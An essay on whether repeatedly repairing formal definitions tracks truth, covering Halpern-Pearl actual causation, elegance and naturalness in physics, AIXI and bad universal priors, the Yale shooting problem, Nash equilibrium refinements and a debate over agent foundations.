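Causal graphs show what would happen if we intervened, but lawyers and engineers often want to know which event caused something that has already happened. Philosophers call this kind of causation actual causation. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of it in 2001 and a revised one in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. These revisions are a good test of whether repeatedly repairing a definition amounts to fitting it to our intuitions.

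Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. All three definitions handle this by holding some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because none of the facts we may hold fixed makes the bottle's breaking depend on it.

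The 2001 version lets us test whether one event caused another by supposing that other things had been different. In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because it would have made the difference if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version also requires that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die when we make only some of these suppositions. If we suppose only that C doesn't shoot, B still doesn't fire and the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

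The next problem was harder. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a drink, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this adds an antidote. By the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, which most people reject. Now suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Most people say that each match was a cause of the fire. But the two cases have the same structure. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, the forest burns if the first match or the second is dropped, and in each case both conditions hold. Any definition that considers only the equations and the values of the variables must therefore classify both cases the same way.

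Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. In both stories, neither event alone is then a cause, but the two together are. This is an odd verdict on the arsonists, though Halpern can say that each match is part of a cause. To separate the stories, we can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison. It did not, and if we hold that fact fixed, poison would have killed the victim. The assassin's restraint is therefore a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause.

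Lakatos calls this kind of move monster-adjustment. One keeps the definition and reinterprets the counterexample so that it no longer counts as one. A pupil called Rho, for instance, insists that a star-shaped solid that seems to break Euler's formula really has sixty triangular faces, and so obeys it. In the bodyguard's case there is a reason to look again, because a chemical reaction takes place in one story and not in the other, which is a real difference between them. The danger is that people will add variables only when they dislike the verdict.

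In *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and eight co-authors attacked the whole method, objecting that people generalize from intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases. With two yes-or-no causes there are 16 possible rules for the effect and 4 situations, which gives 64 cases. With four causes there are 1,048,576. Many of these differ only in how we label them, but the literature discusses perhaps a few dozen stories, and they showed that larger cases produce new puzzles. They also saw no reason to think that philosophers' verdicts tell us how people ought to judge, and little psychological evidence that they describe how people do judge. They claimed that this method will not find a correct account, but did not claim that finding one is impossible.

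The 2005 revision fits their description fairly well, because it added a requirement that dealt with a particular story. The 2015 revision is easier to defend. It replaced a complicated condition with a shorter one, based on the principle that a question about what actually happened should depend on the facts as they were. Halpern also proved that anything the 2015 version counts as part of a cause is part of a cause by the 2005 version too, so the revision could not add parts of causes to suit one story while removing them to suit another.

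The definitions have had uses that do not depend on those stories. When software finds a fault in a chip design, it produces a long record of the signals leading up to the failure. Ilan Beer and colleagues used the Halpern-Pearl approach in an IBM tool that marks the signal values responsible. If the marks are misleading, the engineer looks in the wrong part of the design and the fault remains, so engineers can test the approach without relying on intuitions about the stories.

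## Are elegance and simplicity reliable guides to a correct theory?

Halpern's 2015 definition of actual causation appeals partly because it is shorter than the one it replaced. Many people treat elegance as a sign that a theory is right, though Shimi warned theorists against demanding it. Physicists have relied on elegance more openly than most, so their record is a good test of how reliable it is.

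People who call a theory elegant may have different qualities in mind. Physicists tend to find a theory beautiful if it has a lot of symmetry, or if changing one part would spoil the rest. A theory is simple if it has a short description. It is natural if it doesn't need unexplained, very precise values for its constants. A theory can have some of these qualities without the others. Supersymmetry, for example, gives every known particle a heavier partner. Many physicists find it beautiful and hoped it would make particle physics more natural, but even its minimal version adds about a hundred constants, so it isn't simple.

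### The case for trusting beauty

The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1963 that it matters more for equations to be beautiful than for them to fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who found an elegant equation for the electron but put it aside because it gave the wrong spectrum for hydrogen. The mismatch arose because the electron has spin, which nobody knew at the time. The example supports Dirac less than it seems to, because Schrödinger's equation turned out to be correct for particles without spin, not for the electron.

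Eugene Wigner argued in 1960 that mathematics works unreasonably well in physics. Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4%, yet it proved accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. A formula fitted to rough data would not normally keep matching the data as measurements became more precise.

When someone asked Albert Einstein what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse had refuted general relativity, he replied, "Then I would have felt sorry for the dear Lord", as the physicist Gian Francesco Giudice recounts in *Naturally Speaking* (2008). But Einstein had evidence as well as beauty to go on, because by 1915 he had used the theory to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit, with no constant to adjust.

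### Beautiful theories that failed

In 1595 Johannes Kepler asked why there were six planets. There are exactly five Platonic solids, such as the cube, whose faces are identical regular polygons and whose corners are all alike. Kepler nested the five solids inside one another and separated them with spheres, which gave six spheres, one for each planet. The geometry determines how large each sphere is compared with the next one out:

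| Planets | Solid between them | Ratio from the geometry | Ratio of average distances from the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and Saturn | Cube | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Mars and Jupiter | Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Earth and Mars | Dodecahedron | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Venus and Earth | Icosahedron | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Mercury and Venus | Octahedron | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Kepler also gave the spheres some thickness, because each planet's distance from the Sun varies. According to Giudice, the scheme matched observations well within the accuracy of the time. But Kepler could choose the order of the solids, and the 120 possible orders give 30 different sequences of ratios, so the match was less impressive than it seemed. We now know of eight planets, and we learn nothing important about the fundamental laws from their number or their distances.

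Dirac had a similar failure. He noticed three huge numbers, all close to 10⁴⁰, including the ratio of the electric force to the gravitational force between a proton and an electron. He decided that they had to stay in proportion as the universe aged, so gravity must be getting weaker. But stronger gravity in the past would have made the Sun bright enough to boil the Earth's oceans when life already existed. Robert Dicke later found a more mundane explanation. Observers can exist only after stars have made carbon and before most stars burn out, and in a universe of that age the three numbers are bound to be large.

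A more recent case is the theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, the simplest to unite the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces under a single symmetry. It also explained why the charges of the proton and the electron are exactly opposite. In this theory quarks can turn into particles like the electron, so protons must eventually decay. Calculations put the proton's average lifetime at around 10³⁰ years, give or take a factor of ten or so. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 22,500 tonnes of water, which contains about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. Even with a lifetime of 10³¹ years, about 750 would decay each year. The experiment has found no convincing evidence of a decay, and its lower limit on the proton's lifetime for the decay that the theory favours is above 10³⁴ years.

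The broader idea of unifying the forces has not been ruled out, because more complicated versions allow longer lifetimes for the proton. In *Has elegance betrayed physics?* (2018), the physicist Frank Wilczek points out that another main prediction of unified theories, that neutrinos have small masses, came true.

### Constants that look too precise

Arguments from naturalness usually concern a measured quantity that is the difference between two much larger ones. If two people independently wrote down thirty-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, we would suspect that something connected them. Similarly, when a theory needs two large contributions to cancel almost exactly, physicists suspect that it is incomplete.

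This reasoning worked for the charm quark. Two kinds of neutral kaon, a short-lived particle, differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. In the theory of around 1970, the calculated difference grew with the square of the highest energy at which the theory held. To keep it below the measured value, something new had to appear below 2 GeV, about twice a proton's mass energy. Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had proposed a fourth quark that would stop the growth. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the kaons to estimate its mass before anyone had seen it, and experimenters soon found it at about 1.2 GeV. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) calls this the biggest achievement of naturalness. *Kaon and Charm Physics* gives Gaillard and Lee's estimate as "a few GeV" and cautions that the formula was too simplified for its accuracy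 to mean much.

The same reasoning applied to the Higgs boson gave a limit of about 1 TeV, or 1,000 GeV. Contributions to the Higgs mass grow with energy. If nothing new appeared up to the energies where quantum effects on gravity matter, the contributions would have to cancel to one part in 10³². Giudice compares this to balancing a pencil as long as the solar system on a tip one millimetre wide. Supersymmetry would remove the problem if the partner particles were not too heavy, because their contributions would cancel those of the known particles.

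Physicists predicted from this that if the constants needed to be no more precise than about one part in ten, the partners would appear at LEP2, a collider that CERN ran before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Neither collider has found them, and by 2018 physicists expected any partners to be heavier than about 1.5 TeV. *The Practice of Naturalness* (2019) dates the start of a "post-naturalness era" to 2013, after the LHC's first run. Giudice, who in 2008 had left the question for the LHC to settle, titled a 2017 essay *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era*.

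An older and worse failure of naturalness is the energy of empty space. For that energy to be natural, current theories would have to break down at about 0.003 eV, roughly a thousandth of the energy of a particle of visible light, but they work well at energies trillions of times higher.

### Hossenfelder and her critics

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, argues that naturalness was never a sound principle. Calling a value improbable requires a probability distribution, and nobody knows the distribution from which nature's constants came, or whether there is one. Physicists usually assume, often without saying so, that a constant could have been anything between about −1 and 1. Values near 10⁻¹⁴ look improbable under that assumption but typical if we assume a range 10⁻¹⁴ wide, so the conclusion depends on the range we assume.

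She accepts such arguments when people know the distribution, as astronomers do for distances between stars. Before astronomers knew that distribution, the same kind of argument misled them. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody could see this. So Copernicus had to place the stars at least 1,500,000 Earth radii away, although the ancient estimate for Saturn, the farthest planet then known, was only 20,000. That looked unnatural, but he was right that the stars are very far away.

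Hossenfelder also says the charm quark is, to her knowledge, the only prediction anyone has made from naturalness. Defenders often cite two other successes, involving the electron and the pion, but people recognized those as naturalness problems only after experimenters had found the new particles.

James Wells (2018), in *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism*, agrees that any claim about plausibility needs a probability distribution, and shows that the judgment also depends heavily on the question asked. If two numbers are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the most likely difference between them is 0, which makes a tiny difference seem unremarkable, but the probability that they differ by less than 0.001 is only about 0.2%.

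But Wells rejects complete scepticism because it implies that if experiments exclude 99% of the possible values of a theory's constants, the theory remains exactly as plausible as before. Few physicists, even sceptics, reason that way about supersymmetry. Wells prefers the moderate view that most correct theories are natural and a few are not.

Wilczek's reply, which is about beauty more broadly, says that symmetry is at the core of the standard model, the current theory of particles, and helped physicists discover it. He argues that "we need more beautiful ideas, not fewer". In his view, Hossenfelder's real target is self-satisfied theorists who stop caring about experiments. His defense of symmetry is compatible with most of her case against naturalness, since a symmetry restricts what can happen and so can fail a test. The record supports using beauty to choose which theories to test first,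 but it gives little reason to believe a theory that has not passed a test. Naturalness has a weaker record, with one clear success and several failures.

### AIXI in one line

Simplicity looks like a safer guide because we can measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this kind of measure to define an ideal agent, which he called AIXI. One version of the definition fits on a line:

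aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ. The parentheses after each argmax, max or Σ name what it ranges over. It is easiest to start at the right:

- **q and U.** U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the world. It takes the agent's actions, a₁ to aₘ, and outputs what the agent would perceive, e₁ to eₘ. Each percept e includes a reward r, which is a number.
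- **2^(−ℓ(q)).** This is the weight of a program that is ℓ(q) bits long. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has about a millionth. The percepts before step k have already happened, so programs that contradict them drop out, and that is how AIXI learns.
- **[rₖ + … + rₘ].** This is the total reward from the present step, k, to the agent's last step, m.
- **max and Σ in turn.** AIXI plans ahead rather like a chess player. At each future step it considers every percept that might follow each action, weights it by the programs that predict it, and picks the action with the best total.
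- **argmax.** The result is the action to take now.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit its history. Under the 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives nothing. Under the 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI presses left.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can carry out the full sum over all programs. Hutter meant it as a standard for other agents. The formalism looks very good because it combines planning, learning and a preference for simple hypotheses without any constants to tune. But the definition does not specify the universal machine U, and there are many to choose from. On a machine with a different programming language, the left-button world might take 12 bits and the right-button world 10, in which case AIXI would press right.

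### When the choice of machine ruins the agent

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's predictor, which weights programs in the same way. If one machine can imitate another with a 100-bit translator program, no hypothesis is more than 100 bits longer on the first machine than on the second. On any sequence that a program can generate, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program. Changing the machine therefore raises this limit by at most a fixed amount.

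Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such protection. For any behaviour that a program can produce, such as sitting still forever, they construct a universal machine that gives most of the weight to a world that seems normal while the agent keeps to that behaviour, but in which its reward is zero forever once it does anything else.

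Suppose long-run reward is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and this world has 99% of the weight. Getting up is then worth at most 0.01, even if it would bring the highest possible reward in every other world. If sitting still is worth 0.02, AIXI sits still. While it sits, it sees the same things whether or not getting up would be punished, so the 99% never changes. Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, an agent learns only about the actions it tries.

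By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the bad machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs in this case. The ordinary machine needs more than that to run the bad machine's programs, because the translator has to describe the behaviour the bad machine enforces.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable worlds, weighted as in AIXI. AIXI scores highest if the test uses the same universal Turing machine as AIXI does. With a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest.

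Another result in AIXI's favour turned out to be vacuous. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any two agents that behave differently, some world rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does.

### Replies and repairs

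It is hard to exclude the bad machines as contrived, because we would have to say what makes a machine natural without favouring one in advance. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but found that the method gives no answer. We could require a short translator to and from some reference machine, but Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out that we would then have to choose the reference machine. Hossenfelder's complaint about probability distributions is similar. The measure of simplicity is exact only after someone has chosen a language, and the length of a description cannot justify that choice.

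A second approach makes the agent explore. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a world at random in proportion to the current weights, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. The agent that sits still would eventually pick a world without the punishment and get up. If nothing bad happened, the program predicting the punishment would be ruled out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also presents such exploration as a way to alleviate AIXI's problems.

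In 2013 Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must sometimes take actions that it calculates are probably very harmful or dangerous. Falling into an inescapable trap doesn't count against it either, because every action there may be equally bad, so any action is the best available. Leike and Hutter left open what a good standard for general agents would be.

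A bad choice of universal machine doesn't harm AIXI in every setting. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it predicts sequences well whichever machine is chosen, because threats about later rewards cannot influence it. Solomonoff's predictor can also fail, but its failures are much milder because they affect only a set of sequences with probability zero. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found a universal predictor that fails to converge on a Martin-Löf random sequence, and Joel Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended this to more ways of generating data.

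Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard. People also learned from AIXI's failure, because its one-line definition made it possible to prove that a preference for simple hypotheses, which is enough for a predictor, is not enough for an agent.

### Is there a clean theory of limited agents?

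AIXI is elegant partly because it has unlimited computing power. Real agents have limited time and memory, and researchers disagree about whether an equally elegant theory of them exists.

In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth says he is about 65% confident that a common slogan in agent foundations is wrong. He compares agency to life. Organisms share principles such as evolution, and all face thermodynamic limits, but they work through many different mechanisms. Wyeth thinks expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents, but he doesn't expect a very clean theory of bounded ones, partly for reasons from theoretical computer science.

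Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that expected utility maximization has many anomalies and limitations, which suggest that a much better paradigm has yet to be found. He imagined physicists before Einstein who admitted they were confused about space and time, and argued that it would have been a mistake to dismiss their confusion because their equations already made accurate predictions.

Wyeth answered that Einstein had a specific problem to solve, the constant speed of light, and that most progress outside physics doesn't replace one elegant theory with another. He also sees AI safety as an engineering problem, closer to landing on the moon than to inventing relativity. Ngo accepted that the main disagreement was whether a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

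Another reader argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of unbounded ones as the limits are relaxed, just as new physical theories reproduce old ones in the cases where the old ones worked. Wyeth pointed out that any such theory must meet this condition, but that the condition is not evidence that one exists, which seems right. The reader also objected to the moon landing comparison and said AI safety was at about the stage of the first rocket equation.

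Physics gives Ngo less support than his analogy suggests, because its elegant successes are mostly fundamental laws. Kepler mistakenly expected the same neatness from the arrangement of the planets, which depends on history. Bounded agents may be more like planets in this respect, since what a limited agent should do depends on its hardware and surroundings. Logical induction is some evidence to the contrary, since it gives one short criterion for reasoners that haven't had time to work everything out, although most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

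tsvibt, who also replied to Wyeth, thinks there is a middle ground between a complete elegant theory and a collection of unrelated facts. A laptop's operating system can never be very short, because it has to deal with a keyboard, a screen and several kinds of memory, but it is far easier to understand as layers of well-chosen ideas than as machine code. Biologists in 1900 had Darwin's theory but were still missing basic concepts of life, such as the networks through which genes control one another. A theory of bounded agents could be as untidy as modern biology and still be a large advance on what we have now.

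## When does mathematical work lose touch with the problem that prompted it?

People can go on developing a formalism for years after it has stopped helping with the problem they made it for. They may not notice, because the theorems are true and there are always more to prove. The best-known warning about this is von Neumann's *The Mathematician* (1947). He thought that mathematical ideas mostly originate in experience, but that mathematicians then choose what to work on mainly by aesthetic standards. Physicists have less freedom, because they have to resolve the contradictions they keep running into, usually between theory and experiment, while a mathematician who gets stuck can turn to something else.

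Von Neumann thought this freedom became dangerous when a subject moved far from its source in experience. People can then follow the line of least resistance, and the subject splits into insignificant branches until it is "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". He compared this to a style of art turning baroque, and the only remedy he knew was to bring in ideas from experience again. He thought a subject might avoid this if neighbouring subjects stayed closer to experience or if the people in it had exceptional taste. He also noted that mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in mind, and physicists later found both very useful. So distance from experience is a risk, but it does not prove that a subject has failed. Von Neumann left out his examples of baroque mathematics because he considered them too technical, so his warning is hard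 to apply to a particular case.

Imre Lakatos, who invented the class that argued about polyhedra, later proposed a sharper test for the sciences. He judged whole research programmes, in which scientists protect a core of assumptions by adjusting others. A programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate objections. When Uranus departed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they supposed there was another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

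Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can use Lakatos's test to decide when to give up on one. Theorists can still use the test to decide what to look for. In a formal theory, the closest equivalent of a new fact is the right answer to a case that nobody used in building the theory.

### Load, wait, shoot

In the 1980s, many AI researchers hoped to write down common sense in formal logic. They needed a logic for default reasoning, in which we assume that things are typical until we learn otherwise. A student who meets an adviser every Thursday expects to meet next Thursday, but drops the expectation on hearing that the adviser will be away. Ordinary logic can't represent this, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Around 1980, John McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, and the team of Drew McDermott and Jon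 Doyle each published a nonmonotonic logic, in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion.

Researchers expected these logics to solve the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. To deduce that he is still awake, we need an axiom that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep, and similar axioms for a huge number of other events and facts. McCarthy instead proposed one general rule, that a fact true before an event is still true afterwards unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact. His method, circumscription, then assumes no more abnormalities than the axioms require.

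Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested formal default reasoning on a short story now called the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a living man. According to the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting the man with a loaded gun kills him, which is an exception to the default that he stays alive. The axioms don't connect waiting with any change. Everyone who hears the story concludes that the man dies.

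Circumscription does not allow this conclusion. At least one abnormality has to happen, because if nothing changes before the shot, the shot kills him. But there are two ways to get by with only one:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Shooting ends his life |
| Unexpected history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

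Neither history's abnormalities are a subset of the other's, so circumscription doesn't favor either history. It supports only conclusions that hold in both, so it can't determine whether the man is alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott explained the trouble by building each history step by step. If we start at the beginning and assume that everything is normal as we go, we get the expected history. If we start at the end, we first assume that, as normal, the man stays alive through the shooting. It follows that the gun wasn't loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Nothing in the logic favours working forwards. They found the same problem in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and it remained when they represented time differently.

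A nonmonotonic logic should sometimes leave a question open. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, we should not conclude either way about whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. But the shooting story contains only one default rule, and nobody disagrees about how it ends.

Hanks and McDermott also described how the field had missed this. Logicians had studied the technical properties of the new logics. People working on practical problems, such as understanding stories, had used default rules informally, usually in the unstated hope that the logic would support them. Very few researchers had checked whether the logics gave the intended answers to practical problems. Hanks and McDermott's check used four axioms and three events, and it came about six years after the logics.

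Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz soon proposed repairs. Shoham preferred histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which excludes the unexpected history because its abnormality occurs during the wait, before the shot. Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a theorist could make it remove earlier abnormalities first. Hanks and McDermott replied that the preference for late abnormalities was now the real theory. A theorist had to find it by thinking about time, and then look for a complicated axiom that produced it. They predicted that such axioms would usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

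The preference for late changes also fails on other stories. Henry Kautz gave the example of someone who parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. The rule implies that the car vanished at the last possible moment, although it could have vanished at any time during the day.

Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, noted the "flurry of responses" to the problem and added their own. Their principle was that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. Shooting a living man with a loaded gun is then abnormal even if the gun is not loaded at that point in the story, so both histories have to include that abnormality. Supposing that waiting unloads the gun therefore adds a second abnormality without removing the first. In 1991 Reiter showed how to solve the problem without default reasoning. For each fact, we list every event that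 can change it and state that nothing else does. The gun is loaded if someone has just loaded it, or if it was loaded before and nobody has just unloaded it.

By Lakatos's standard, the preference for late changes looks degenerating, since it dealt with one story and failed on the next. Reiter's approach did better, because researchers used axioms like his to build Golog, a language for programming robots. But planning programs had used a similar rule since the early 1970s, that an action changes only the facts its description lists, so the logicians had partly caught up with the programmers.

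McDermott drew a harsher conclusion in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), which attacked the project of basing AI on logic. Reichgelt (1987) noted that McCarthy, Hayes and McDermott himself had all held the view under attack. Doyle, who had once been McDermott's co-author, largely agreed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) that most reasoning is not deduction. Israel, in *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), compared McDermott to disillusioned Communists who become fiercer than born conservatives, but allowed that he was too reasonable to fit the comparison fully. McCarthy's note *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986) called some of McDermott's difficulties real and others imaginary. McCarthy stayed optimistic, but granted that the work might take a long time. The programs that handle such stories easily today learned to do so from huge amounts of text, without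 being given axioms about guns.

Hanks and McDermott needed only a story to show that these logics failed, because everyone agreed on the story's ending before anyone applied the formalism.

### The refinements of Nash equilibrium

Game theorists also tested their definitions on small stories, but they often disagreed about how the stories should end. Their central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Many games have several equilibria, and some seem unreasonable.

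Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that a rival controls. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the rival gets 2. If it enters, the rival can share the market, which gives each of them 1, or start a price war, which costs each of them 1. In one equilibrium, the firm enters and the rival shares. In another, the firm stays out because the rival plans a price war. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, since the rival never has to carry out the plan. Yet if the firm did enter, the rival would do better to share, so the threat is empty.

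In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a refinement, an extra condition meant to remove equilibria like this. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own, including parts that the players never reach. Other refinements dealt with cases that this one missed. Selten later asked which equilibria survive if players occasionally make mistakes. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson required players to have sensible beliefs at every point about what has already happened. By the late 1980s game theorists had also defined proper, persistent, stable and divine equilibria.

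A game that In-Koo Cho and Kreps published in 1987 shows how delicate the reasoning became. A stranger is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. He has beer or quiche for breakfast, and an onlooker who sees this decides whether to fight him. The onlooker wants to fight only a weak stranger. Strong strangers prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. The stranger gains 1 from having his preferred breakfast and 2 from avoiding a fight.

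In one equilibrium every stranger eats quiche, because the onlooker would take a beer drinker to be weak and fight him. Cho and Kreps argued that this belief makes no sense. A weak stranger already gets 3 from eating quiche in peace and could get at most 2 from beer. A strong stranger gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. Only a strong stranger has a reason to switch, so the onlooker should leave beer drinkers alone. Strong strangers would then drink beer, and the equilibrium fails.

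Cho and Kreps discussed an objection by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If all the strong strangers switch to beer, anyone still eating quiche must be weak and will have to fight, so he gets only 1. He would rather drink beer in peace and get 2, so a beer drinker might be weak. In this game the onlooker should still leave beer drinkers alone, because most strangers are strong, but the argument that beer proves strength fails. In other games, the same objection can also change the conclusion.

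Kreps became a leading critic of refinements. In 1988 he, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine argued that a theorist should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if it would be reasonable in an almost identical game. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the market is unusual, meaning that the rival gains from a price war and the firm gains from entering even if there is one. Only the firm knows whether the market is unusual. If the firm enters only when it is, the rival is right to respond to entry with a price war, and the firm is right to stay out of an ordinary market. The supposedly foolish equilibrium is therefore sensible in a game that has hardly changed.

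In *Game Theory and Economic Modelling* (1990), Kreps also questioned how refinements treat moves that should never happen under the theory. A player who sees such a move has evidence that the theory is wrong about the opponent, yet most refinements assume that the player goes on trusting it for the rest of the game. In 1995 another game theorist, Ken Binmore, complained that there were so many refinements that one could justify almost any Nash equilibrium with one of them. If he was right, calling an equilibrium rational had become almost meaningless.

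In the early 1990s Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested the refinements by having people play games like the one about breakfast. With some payoffs the players settled on the equilibrium Cho and Kreps favoured, but with others they moved towards the one Cho and Kreps had ruled out. How people had played in the early rounds seemed to matter more than the refinement did.

Selten's first refinement and Kreps and Wilson's are standard in economics textbooks, often in a simplified form. Economists also still use Cho and Kreps's argument to study how people signal their abilities. These ideas help economists decide whether to believe a threat, a promise or a signal, which they already needed to do. Most of the finer distinctions interested only specialists. Many theorists turned instead to how players learn or evolve towards an equilibrium, a process people can observe. This is close to the remedy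 von Neumann recommended.

### The debate over agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations run few experiments and have no equivalent of the shooting story that they all accept as a test. In the discussion beneath Altair's *Agent foundations* in August 2025, the person who wrote the long anonymous comment argued that this leaves them "precisely zero means" of finding out that a theory is wrong for the question. They can keep proving lemmas correctly without discovering the mistake. The commenter accepted that people need philosophy to make sense of what they observe, but complained that mathematics seems rigorous even before anyone has shown that the model fits.

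The commenter cited John Wentworth, who once wrote that theory moving faster than expected while practice moves slower is "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality". According to the commenter, Wentworth later tried to turn his theory into a practical product, failed, and did not seem very worried. A failed product is weak evidence against a theory, since products can fail for other reasons. But Wentworth had named a warning sign in advance, which few theorists do, and naming one is only useful if someone changes their plans when it appears.

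The commenter was replying to the reader aysja, who had answered the long comment with a list of concepts that people reached by philosophical or mathematical thinking. Besides Galileo's ideas and information theory, it includes:

- Albert Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity
- Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics
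- Rolf Landauer's lower limit on the energy it takes to erase a bit
- the logic of Aristotle, Gottlob Frege and George Boole
- Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material is an aperiodic crystal, meaning a solid whose structure never simply repeats
- Turing machines

Most of the people on this list started from a definite difficulty, though they often did no experiments of their own. Einstein had a conflict between mechanics and the theory of light; Szilard had Maxwell's demon, which seemed to violate the second law of thermodynamics; and Turing had Hilbert's question. Von Neumann noted that problems in physics sometimes come from a contradiction within accepted theory, and that general relativity arose this way. Such a difficulty tests an idea much as an experiment does, because the idea either removes it or doesn't. So the list is better evidence that people can do this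 work without experiments than that they can do it without a definite problem.

Another reader, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed theory of elementary particles. He argued that researchers in both fields have chosen subjects that experiments can't reach, namely extremely small distances in string theory and idealized superintelligent systems in agent foundations. In his view, both fields use observable phenomena mainly as targets to overfit their models to.

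Altair replied that this was a misconception. He wants a theory of what agency is that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. Showell answered that he had meant the field's method, not its goal, and that he would like to see the predictions.

Cole Wyeth, who doubts that there is a clean theory of limited agents, predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the kind of distribution that Solomonoff's predictor uses, and apparently they do. By Lakatos's standard this is a success, since Wyeth made the prediction before he knew the result. But the result is about how well models predict, and we learn little from it about what makes something an agent. Wyeth called the connection very loose.

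Agent foundations may be in an even worse position than string theory. In the same discussion, Mitchell Porter pointed out that a correct version of string theory has to reproduce the masses of the known particles and the strengths of their interactions, though these are hard to calculate. Agent theorists have no agreed list of facts that a correct theory must reproduce.

Altair also clarified that he does want contact with reality, and that by "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions are realistic, and plans to work out applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims, which he said might take a few more years. That is a reasonable plan, but nobody can judge whether the programme is progressive or degenerating until he has a theory.

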